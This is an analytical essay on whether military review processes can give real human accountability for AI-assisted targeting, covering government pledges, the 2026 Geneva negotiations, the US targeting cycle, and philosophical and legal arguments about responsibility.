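# Human accountability for AI-assisted targeting: whether military review processes can support it

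## The accountability principles, the operators and the review of targets

Targeting is the military process of deciding what to attack, in what order and with which weapons. Staffs once did this work with photographs, maps and card indexes. Since the late 2010s armed forces have handed parts of it to software that recognises objects in imagery, sifts intercepted communications, ranks possible targets and suggests weapons for them. Nearly all governments that buy such software promise to uphold the human-accountability principle, which holds that a human will exercise judgement over each use of force involving AI and that a human will answer for it.

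In practice, the promise of human accountability applies to operators, meaning everyone who uses the software's output in targeting. An intelligence analyst decides whether the software has labelled an object in an image correctly. A targeting officer prepares the case for striking it and chooses a weapon. A legal adviser tells the commander whether the strike would be lawful, and the commander approves or refuses it. These people are accountable for different things, and ministers who promise "a human in the loop" seldom say which of them they mean.

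Having a person present also does little to show that the principle is met, since one person can sign a great many approvals in an hour. The principle requires effective review by someone with enough time, independent information and authority to change the outcome.

### What governments have promised

The earliest of the main texts is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for all AI. NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use in October 2021. The British Ministry of Defence followed in November 2024 with JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication (an internal rulebook) on "dependable" AI. More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence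 and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The newest wording is in a report that an expert group under a UN weapons convention finished in September 2026.

| Text | Words on the human role | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | Personnel "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | All the department's AI | Department policy |
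| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding inside the department |
| NATO principles (2021) | "Clear human responsibility shall apply" | AI that NATO and its members use in defence | Political commitment |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Human responsibility "clearly established", with defined means of human control | All AI in UK defence | Binding inside the ministry |
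| Political Declaration (2023) | Use "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | All military AI | Not legally binding |
| UN expert group's report (2026) | "Control and human judgment" | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not legally binding |

The American texts rely heavily on the word "appropriate". The US delegation told the UN talks in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgement varies by weapon and setting. This is reasonable for weapons, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile can't review each shot. But it also means that the directive gives no way to tell whether a given review was good enough. No text in the table sets a minimum time per target or a number of reviewers, or lists what a reviewer must be able to see. JSP 936 comes closest to institutional detail by requiring each part of British defence to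 name a senior officer who answers for its AI. States that endorse the Political Declaration undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly so that they don't defer to it too readily.

AI companies have begun to put the principle into contracts. In late February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He listed "human responsibility for the use of force" among the principles that the two sides had written into it. The operative clause, as OpenAI published it, bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends on that policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets.

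The loosest version of the principle is also the most prominent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported the same month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks recorded such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. An earlier understanding was narrower and firmer. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in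 its published account of the meeting. Requiring only that humans be "involved" is a weaker standard, because an analyst who glances at a screen meets it.

### The wording that came out of Geneva

Diplomats have argued over the exact wording longest at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Their Group of Governmental Experts worked for three years on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador in the chair, told delegates that the agreed elements include a requirement for control and human judgement, details of how people exercise them, and measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference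 of the High Contracting Parties*.

One of the sharpest disputes was over the order of the words. ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in March 2026 had "context appropriate human judgment and control". The final text has "control and human judgment". The South Korean weekly 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), traced the difference to a distinction that Pakistan's delegation had drawn a year earlier. In that account, judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken the feasible steps to reduce it. Control means the practical power to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. Pakistan and Portugal were among the states that objected to the new order, arguing that "control" alone need not mean control by a human.

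This disagreement matters for accountability because a person can easily have the ability to judge a strike without the power to stop it, or the reverse. A legal adviser may correctly judge that a strike is unlawful but have no power to stop it. A commander with the power to stop it may have no basis for the decision except the machine's recommendation.

Other passages disappeared altogether in the last week. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states in August to keep the requirement that an autonomous weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ban on using one whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the final report and found that both had been removed, along with a limit on the number of attacks a system may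 carry out by itself. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied by defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Its removal is probably the most serious of the cuts for anyone who later has to establish who was responsible for a bad strike, because an investigator without such records has to rely on what people remember.

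Several governments also indicated that they thought they had conceded little. Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript from the final day. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. Austria's delegate regretted late deletions by "a few delegations", though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

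The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate the treaty, because the United States, Russia and others opposed it, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but their number has little effect because decisions require consensus.

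Delegates disagreed far less about where responsibility lies. Humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. In March the draft still included a line that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. A separate question is how much an individual must have known and controlled before blame is fair, and philosophers and lawyers have built competing theories about it.

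### Software that recommends and weapons that select

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, but most AI systems now used in targeting are decision support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or actions and leave the decision to a person.

Such a system typically works in stages. A classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, searches drone or satellite footage, draws a box round each object that resembles a category it has learned, and scores the match. Other software links the object to phone traffic, earlier reports or a pattern of movement. A ranking step sorts the results by the commander's priorities, and some systems also propose an aircraft and a bomb. The system then waits for a person to accept, reject or change the proposal, or to ask for more information.

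The UN group describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by its human operator. The Israeli-made Harpy is a simple example. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals of the type stored in its memory, and dives on the source. A person chooses the area and the type of radar, but not the particular radar the Harpy attacks.

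In den Bosch made the boundary more precise on the last day of the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If the people planning an attack choose a particular enemy formation, they have selected the target. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to strike, the system selects the target.

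The line between analysis software and autonomous weapons blurs when armed forces connect their systems. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari imagined a network in which one sensor captures the data, an analytical engine processes it and a weapon acts on the result, with the parts changing roles as circumstances change. Because the UN wording depends on capability and on components merely "operating together", an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can send its results to one. States might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons, and Sari doubted whether the delegates had intended that.

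If a person approves each target, though, the system still counts as decision support, regardless of how long that person looked or what else they could see. A minimal review can therefore be enough to keep a system outside the autonomous-weapons rules. A newer UN forum, described in Vestner and Cleobury's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), covers military uses of AI in general, so decision support may be discussed there in its own right.

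People can rely on machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst with this bias might agree that a bus is a missile launcher because the software labelled it one, or miss an ambulance beside a real launcher because the software didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that one would have done better to follow. For example, a targeting officer who saw the software make a mistake yesterday might dismiss its correct warning today that a building is a clinic. Reviewers have to distinguish good advice from bad, because simply rejecting more of the machine's proposals reduces the first error but risks the second.

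### What the law asks of an attacker

The pledges rest on legal duties that predate the software. The main one for targeting is the duty of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians who may be affected.

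When Britain ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, and other states read it in much the same way. What the standard requires therefore depends on the means available. A staff with software that can search a month of footage in an afternoon can feasibly check more than its predecessors could. But it may also use that speed to propose ten times as many targets, and then argue that nobody had time to check each one. The article does not explicitly address that argument, but a shortage of time is a weak excuse when the commander chose to create it.

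The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The ICRC holds that the main precautions bind every state as customary law, and the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in its Law of War Manual. In July 2023 it revised the manual so that commanders must presume a person or object is protected unless the information available indicates a military objective. Under that rule, commanders need a positive reason to treat a building as a target, and a lack of information about it is not enough.

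### One nomination, from screen to strike

The American system for meeting these duties is the joint targeting cycle, in which a commander sets aims, the staff develops and approves targets that serve them, forces strike, and the staff assesses the result. Commanders are to follow US joint doctrine on the cycle unless exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, are more binding and set the standards for target development, no-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm.

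Suppose software flags a warehouse at the edge of a port town. Trucks come and go at night, and the traffic resembles that at a known store of drone parts.

**Development.** An intelligence analyst examines the imagery, the software's score, any intercepts and whatever the target database already holds on the building. From these, the analyst tries to establish what the place is, exactly where it stands, what it does for the enemy and what a strike on it would achieve. The analyst records the results in an electronic target folder. Once the folder meets the standard that is mandatory for planned targets, the warehouse becomes a target nomination, which is a proposed target put forward for review. People at every later stage work largely from this folder, so an error in it can carry through to their decisions.

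During **vetting**, intelligence staff at the regional command, often with colleagues at national agencies, check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. They see the target folder and can consult their own sources. A planned target must be vetted before it enters the joint target list. Vetting covers only the facts, and others assess whether the strike would be lawful. How much vetting adds depends on whether the vetters go back to the sources, because reading only the folder tests the analyst's write-up and not the intelligence behind it.

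In **validation**, targeting officers, together with operations staff and lawyers, assess whether striking the warehouse serves the commander's aims and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the commander's orders on when troops may use force). They use the folder, the commander's guidance and those rules. Validation is mandatory for every target, including hurried ones. It relies on the facts from vetting, so if the warehouse is a food depot and nobody noticed, even a flawless legal analysis will reach the wrong answer.

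In the no-strike check, which is also mandatory, a targeting officer compares the location with the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. The lack of an entry proves little, because intelligence staff compile the list by hand from databases, other government departments and sometimes aid organisations. A clinic that opened last spring is on the list only if somebody added it. A listed place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and the staff then need specific authority to attack it.

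In collateral damage estimation, a targeting officer chooses a weapon and a specially certified analyst estimates the harm it would do to civilians and civilian buildings near the target. The analyst uses imagery with the weapon's effects radius drawn over it and works through as many as five levels of analysis, stopping at the first that shows the risk to be low. Different fuses, angles of attack or smaller bombs may reduce the risk. The analyst estimates casualties only at the fifth level, using figures on how many people a building of that type usually holds at that hour. The method is mandatory for planned air strikes, with exceptions such as urgent self-defence. Its known omissions include secondary explosions and people who happen to be passing. Its most basic limit is that the analyst assumes earlier steps have identified the target correctly and assesses only the harm to people and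 buildings nearby.

**Legal advice.** A judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer in the US services, reviews the package, as is standard for planned strikes. The lawyer typically sees the folder, the damage estimate and the rules of engagement, and may question the analysts. Department policy requires commands to have legal advisers available, and Article 82 of the protocol has a similar rule for its parties. The lawyer has no veto, but a commander who overrides a clear objection takes a personal risk.

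A commander with authority to order the strike must approve the nomination, sometimes after a board has weighed it against competing targets. The rules of engagement set the rank required, which rises with the expected civilian harm. The commander usually sees less raw material than anyone else in the chain, working from a summary, an image, a figure for expected casualties and the lawyer's opinion. Most pledges about human judgement seem to refer to the commander's judgement.

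**Strike.** Planners assign the mission to a crew, who must follow their orders and the rules of engagement. A crew with a camera on the warehouse may notice children in the yard and must then hold off. A long-range missile has no crew overhead, so a person may have last looked at the site hours or days earlier, unless the staff arranges another look.

To assess a strike, analysts compare images from before and after it, judge the physical damage and recommend whether to strike again. Doctrine calls for assessment after every strike, but its depth depends on whether a drone or satellite is available, and images from above show collapsed roofs much better than they show who was under them. The results are supposed to be used to correct errors in the database and the no-strike list, because otherwise the next analyst starts from the same errors.

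All this describes deliberate targeting, where the staff has hours, days or weeks. If the drone parts are already on a moving truck, the staff switches to dynamic targeting and compresses the sequence into minutes. Somebody must still positively identify the truck, validate it as a target and approve the strike. But the staff mostly skips the separate vetting by other intelligence personnel, and one person may do the work of several. Recommendation software saves the most time in these cases.

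So the commander who approves the strike on the warehouse has personally checked almost none of what makes it lawful. The facts came from an analyst, who may have got them from a classifier. Each later reviewer was entitled to assume that the previous one had done the checking, which is a reasonable way to divide labour in a large staff as long as somebody has done it. Which of these steps must work for a human to have judged this strike and be able to answer for it?

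## Arguments about when an operator can be held responsible

Suppose the warehouse was really a food depot, and the strike killed the night shift. Someone can be responsible for that in two senses. They may have to answer for the strike, which means explaining it, putting things right and perhaps losing their post, or they may deserve blame for it. A person can have to answer for something without deserving blame, as when a minister resigns over a failure that wasn't the minister's fault. Much of the argument about AI in targeting is between people who use "responsible" in different senses.

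Blame has stricter conditions. Philosophers usually require that the person knew the relevant facts or could have found them out, had some control over what happened, and had a fair opportunity to act otherwise. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault. Ignorance therefore doesn't excuse an operator who could easily have checked a nomination and didn't.

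### Knowledge, control and the chance to refuse

The analyst who accepted the software's match for the warehouse saw some imagery and a score. Suppose, for illustration, that the software scans 1,000 warehouses, of which 20 hold drone parts. If it flags 90% of the real stores and 5% of the others, it makes 18 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so only about one flag in four is right. Without these figures, an analyst who sees "match: 0.9" on a screen may take it for near certainty rather than a reason to look further. The developer's figures may not hold in the port town either. The international lawyer Marta Bo points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not predict how the same model performs in new circumstances. What an operator can know therefore depends on whether the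 armed force measures errors where it uses the software and gives operators the results.

The analyst can reject the match and the commander can refuse the strike, which seems to give them control, but neither can change the threshold at which the software flags a building or the number of nominations that arrive. The power to refuse is also useful only to someone who can tell a bad nomination from a good one. A commander who refused a quarter of strikes at random would be using that power without controlling the errors. To do better than chance, a reviewer needs information that the software didn't supply.

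Operators have a fair opportunity to refuse only if they have enough time and their superiors will tolerate a refusal. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish between time that is inherently short, as when a nuclear missile is less than thirty minutes away, and time that is short because superiors expect people to keep up with the machine. If a commander created the shortage, some of the operator's blame for a hurried approval should shift to that commander. They also describe an incentive to accept the system's advice, since an operator who wrongly overrides it will be blamed personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI.

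Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces and treaties to secure these conditions under the name "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to the autonomous weapons debate in 2013 to distinguish real control from a perfunctory press of a button. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision support systems, and require that the people who decide be in a position to assess whether the system's inferences are true, form a considered judgement of its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what is wrong. This standard is close to effective review but puts less weight on authority.

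They also list the roles a human plays in the process, including the "fail-safe", who catches the machine's errors, and the "accountability attractor", to whom responsibility attaches. An armed force can easily have an accountability attractor without a fail-safe, because a signature is enough to make someone the accountability attractor.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody to blame for some of the things an autonomous weapon does. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and because a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control. The commander is harder to blame than an officer whose artillery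 shells land off target, because the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less the commander's order determines whom it kills. Blaming the machine would make sense only if we could punish it, which Sparrow thought would require it to suffer in a way that moved us. He held that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

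Sparrow accepted that human approval of each attack avoids this problem for a while, but he thought a version of it comes back whenever the person relies crucially on an AI's work. His example was a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, the pilot has made a reasonable decision that kills the wrong people. If a human lookout had made the report, we could ask whether the lookout was careless or lying. With software, we have to turn to whoever built, tested or installed it, and they may have good excuses too.

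The size of the responsibility gap Sparrow describes depends on what somebody could have foreseen. An artillery officer has tables showing how widely shells scatter, and so knows the risk of ordering fire. Similarly, if an armed force has tested its targeting software under realistic conditions and recorded how often it fails, whoever approved its use accepted a known risk. The gap remains where nobody has done that testing.

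Critics have objected to his argument on several grounds. Michael Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, called it incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. A shorter version, the Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". That seems right about the classifier that labelled the warehouse, which is software that people built and chose to use, but it doesn't help much with identifying those people. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, denied that responsibility is the crucial moral question and asked instead whether such weapons distribute the risks of war fairly. Even if they are right about the ethics, governments have promised that a human will answer for each strike, and a fair distribution of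 risk wouldn't fulfil that promise.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, offers the most practical reply. It proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Britain has taken a step in this direction by requiring each part of defence to name a senior officer who answers for its AI. Such an arrangement can settle who has to answer, but it can't make that person blameworthy for an error that nobody could have foreseen. It also works only if the named officer suffers some real consequence when a strike goes wrong.

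### Blaming the nearest person

Sparrow worried that nobody would be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried instead that the nearest human operator would be blamed for a failure they had little control over, which would protect the technology's reputation. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

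One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators, facing many alarms at once, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on bad information in a control room that other people had designed.

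Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Elish attributes the difference from Three Mile Island partly to what the technicians could see and partly to timing. The technicians had no sign of a problem except their patients' pain, while the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The public learned of the Therac-25 accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already put the fault on the manufacturer, whereas news of Three Mile Island broke at once.

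A bad air strike resembles Three Mile Island because it makes news quickly and somebody visibly approved it. But Elish draws on only a handful of civilian accidents, and she studies how the American public and press assign blame, which may differ from how a court or a military inquiry does. Armed forces also keep operators' names secret, so the public may have no individual to blame.

Elish expects an operator who accepts a system's bad advice to take the blame for the system, while Amoroso and colleagues expect the operator to be able to avoid blame by pointing to the system. They could both be right if operators expect the system to protect them from blame and then discover that it doesn't. Investigation reports and disciplinary records can help to settle this if they show whom the armed force punished and what those people could have known.

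### Many hands

Everyone involved may also share a little of the blame. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the "problem of many hands".

Many people handled the warehouse's target file. Perhaps the analyst wrote "probable store", the vetter confirmed the coordinates but left out "probable", the lawyer worked from the folder, and the commander read a one-line summary. None of them did anything outrageous. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this works in practice: the person preparing the target feels that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander relied on what looked like good information. As a result, everyone involved can blame the file or the intelligence.

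AI-assisted targeting involves people who were never on the targeting staff. Bo also draws on Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze, who expect a "distributed agency" in which human and machine contributions are hard to separate. People make choices throughout a system's life, when programmers set its basic parameters, workers label the pictures it learns from, and officers decide how to use it. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) add the integrators, who fit the finished system into an existing organisation. When something goes wrong, they write, people blame either "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. Their article is about decisions to go to war, but a targeting staff depends on the same kind of work, such as deciding which databases the software will read and whether the analyst's screen will show an error rate.

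When many people contribute to a targeting decision, accountability can fail in two ways. Investigators may be unable to find out who did what, which better records could fix. Or they may know who did what but find that no single contribution was bad enough to deserve serious blame. Records can't fix this second problem, and the remedy would have to be an office with a duty to oversee the whole targeting process, including the software, and enough power to stop it. Armed forces' rules and organisation charts can show whether anyone has been given that duty and power.

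Bode's point about human choices can support arguments for or against holding an operator responsible. A long chain of people dilutes responsibility, but someone at each step could have prevented the error.

### Oversight that licenses the system

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, is more critical of human review. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. A Ford School (2025) summary of his comments to the *Financial Times* mentions one reason, that overseers have to review many cases on a tight schedule. Second, because the policies assume that people can perform this oversight, they give governments cover to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. Yet *AI Efficiency Can Undermine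 Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

Green wrote about civilian government, but his criticism may apply even more strongly to targeting, because a person's approval is enough to keep a recommendation system out of the talks on autonomous weapons. If that person can't catch the system's errors, the approval does little to protect the people in the strike area.

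The weakness of Green's argument is that it is so general. A targeting officer with a live drone feed and an hour to review a target is in a very different position from a benefits clerk with fifty files. The argument applies to a military system if its reviewers catch few of the errors they are meant to catch, and experiments can estimate how many they catch. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Armed forces could do the testing, but public approval is harder to imagine for a classified system.

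*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) makes a related argument about the commander's legal judgement. The usual test of whether civilian harm would be excessive is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded in good faith from the information available at the time. Dorsey stresses that this judgement depends on values and context and can't be reduced to arithmetic, but she fears that AI will push commanders to treat it that way. Some armed forces already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without higher authorisation. Software that produces fast casualty estimates makes it more tempting to treat the number as the whole assessment. Commanders may also adjust too little from the software's first estimate when new facts arrive, and may lose the skill of making the judgement unaided.

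If the law judges commanders on the information they had, and the software supplied most of it, then relying on the software may count as reasonable. Depending on the software could then help a commander's legal defence even though it weakens the commander's judgement. How far this worry applies depends on how often commanders ask for other information and how often they turn down a strike that falls below the cutoff.

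### Commanders, designers and logs

The oldest reply to these arguments is that commanders have always answered for things they couldn't personally check. Lukas Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler thinks the same holds for AI, and that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. In his view, any accountability gap comes from institutions' choices rather than from the technology itself.

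This is a good answer to who must answer for a strike, but a weaker one to who is to blame. The captain in the naval example can train her officers, watch them work and remove the bad ones, whereas a commander who receives targeting software from headquarters may have had no say in choosing it and no way to correct it. Filler partly deals with this by requiring commanders to know when and why a system is reliable before they delegate anything lethal to it. For this to work, the armed force must share its test results with commanders, let them refuse the system, and actually relieve them after bad strikes. Filler also warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance of a system while accountability concentrates on the people below them, which is very close to Elish's complaint.

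Others would move responsibility to the people who design, test and authorise the software. Michael Santoro, a management professor, made this case in a 2026 piece for West Point's Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers must decide about every white van they see, at the risk of missing an attacker or killing a family. Santoro argues that leaders should set the balance between these errors in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because a tired soldier under time pressure won't balance them consistently. He adds that if the cues soldiers use are systematic enough to guide their decisions, engineers can in principle build those cues into a model.

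He would keep operators, but as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing. Their individual overrides would no longer be the main safeguard. Responsibility would then extend to everyone in the chain, in varying degrees. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known failure, and a procurement officer's responsibility would depend on whether they carried out proper checks. He thinks military justice and the law of armed conflict already contain the necessary distinctions.

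Santoro is right that the balance of errors is a policy decision. But in arguing against overrides, he assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". That is sometimes true, but other operators can phone an analyst who knows the street or wait for a drone to make another pass. Their overrides can then use information that the designer couldn't have included in the system.

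I also doubt that monitoring is the easier job. Elish's article opens with the Uber test car, a Volvo, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, whose whole job was to monitor the system, was looking down. Human-factors researchers have found for decades that people are poor at watching a mostly reliable machine and then taking over in an emergency.

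The proposal also needs investigators who can examine the conduct of designers and purchasers, many of whom are civilians or work for contractors and so mostly fall outside military discipline. If inquiries cover only the unit that launched the strike, no one else will be held to account for their share of the responsibility.

Logs might help establish an operator's responsibility. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that an AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. He distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log might show that a reviewer opened an image for nine seconds and clicked "approve", but not whether the reviewer thought about it or had forty more waiting. It would still help an investigator, as long as the armed force keeps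 the log, protects it from alteration and lets someone outside the unit read it.

### What counts as a crime

Lawyers ask narrower questions than philosophers, and they ask them separately about the state and about individuals.

A state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. If they violate the Geneva Conventions or Additional Protocol I, Article 91 of the protocol makes a state that has joined it liable to pay compensation where the case demands. A claim requires proof of a violation, but not proof that an individual meant any harm. An honest mistake made after every feasible check usually isn't a violation.

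To convict an individual of a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians "intentionally". In 2008, in a case against two Congolese militia leaders, the court's judges read this as requiring direct intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had earlier accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. The difference matters for anyone who approves a machine's nomination despite knowing of a serious risk that the target is a civilian, because that could be reckless without being directly intended.

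| What the person who approved the strike did | Breach of the duty of precaution? | War crime of attacking civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| Made an honest mistake after every feasible check | Usually not | No |
| Carelessly skipped a feasible check | Yes | No |
| Knew of a serious risk that the target was civilian and went ahead | Yes | Disputed between courts |
| Meant to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |

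If an analyst carelessly misses signs that a target is a food depot and the military strikes it, the state has broken the law and may owe compensation, but the analyst hasn't committed a war crime. National military law can still punish the carelessness. American service members, for example, can face a court-martial for negligent dereliction of duty.

According to Bo's reply to him, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks this weakens the whole complaint about AI. A soldier who genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no crime either, so AI creates a new problem only if it makes the existing gap larger. Heller expects AI to make it smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets. Bo answers that we have no good statistics on human errors for comparison, and that human and machine errors increasingly cause each other. She also does not accept that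 the existing gap is inevitable, and suspects that armed forces use the word "mistake" to cover failures of the whole system.

Command responsibility can extend criminal liability above the analyst, but only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower bar than intent. But software isn't a subordinate, and if the analyst made an honest or merely careless mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Other doctrines may fit better. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses work by the lawyer Neha Jain on the rules that courts already apply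 to people who do wrong by directing others.

Amoroso and colleagues suggest another way to hold the people in charge responsible. In their view, a force that knows its system's error rate and uses it on a large scale accepts that it is virtually certain to attack people it is not allowed to attack. If 5% of approved targets are wrong, and the errors are independent, an officer who approves one target takes a one-in-twenty risk. The commander who sets up the process for a hundred strikes can be more than 99% sure that at least one will hit the wrong target. The commander can therefore be more certain that harm will occur than the officers who sign the approvals. But some error is nearly certain in any large air campaign, with or without AI, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the rate was unusually high or that easy checks would have lowered it.

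Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution involving an AI-enabled targeting system as of 2025, so these arguments remain untested in court. She expects that prosecutors will come to rely less on intent and more on whether the accused knew of the risk or could have foreseen it, and that the typical accusation will be a failure to supervise. That would make more operators liable, including some who never had a fair chance to supervise properly. To judge such a case fairly, a court would need to know how many nominations the accused had to check in a shift and how long it takes to check one.

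## Calculations of how much review a targeting staff can deliver

Suppose a targeting staff has 20 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and it receives 1,000 target nominations a day. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the targeting figures that follow, but press reports on Gaza and on the US military's Maven Smart System give some real figures that could replace them. The staff has 160 working hours a day, or 9,600 minutes, which leaves 9.6 minutes for each nomination. If a proper review took two hours, the staff would need 250 reviewers.

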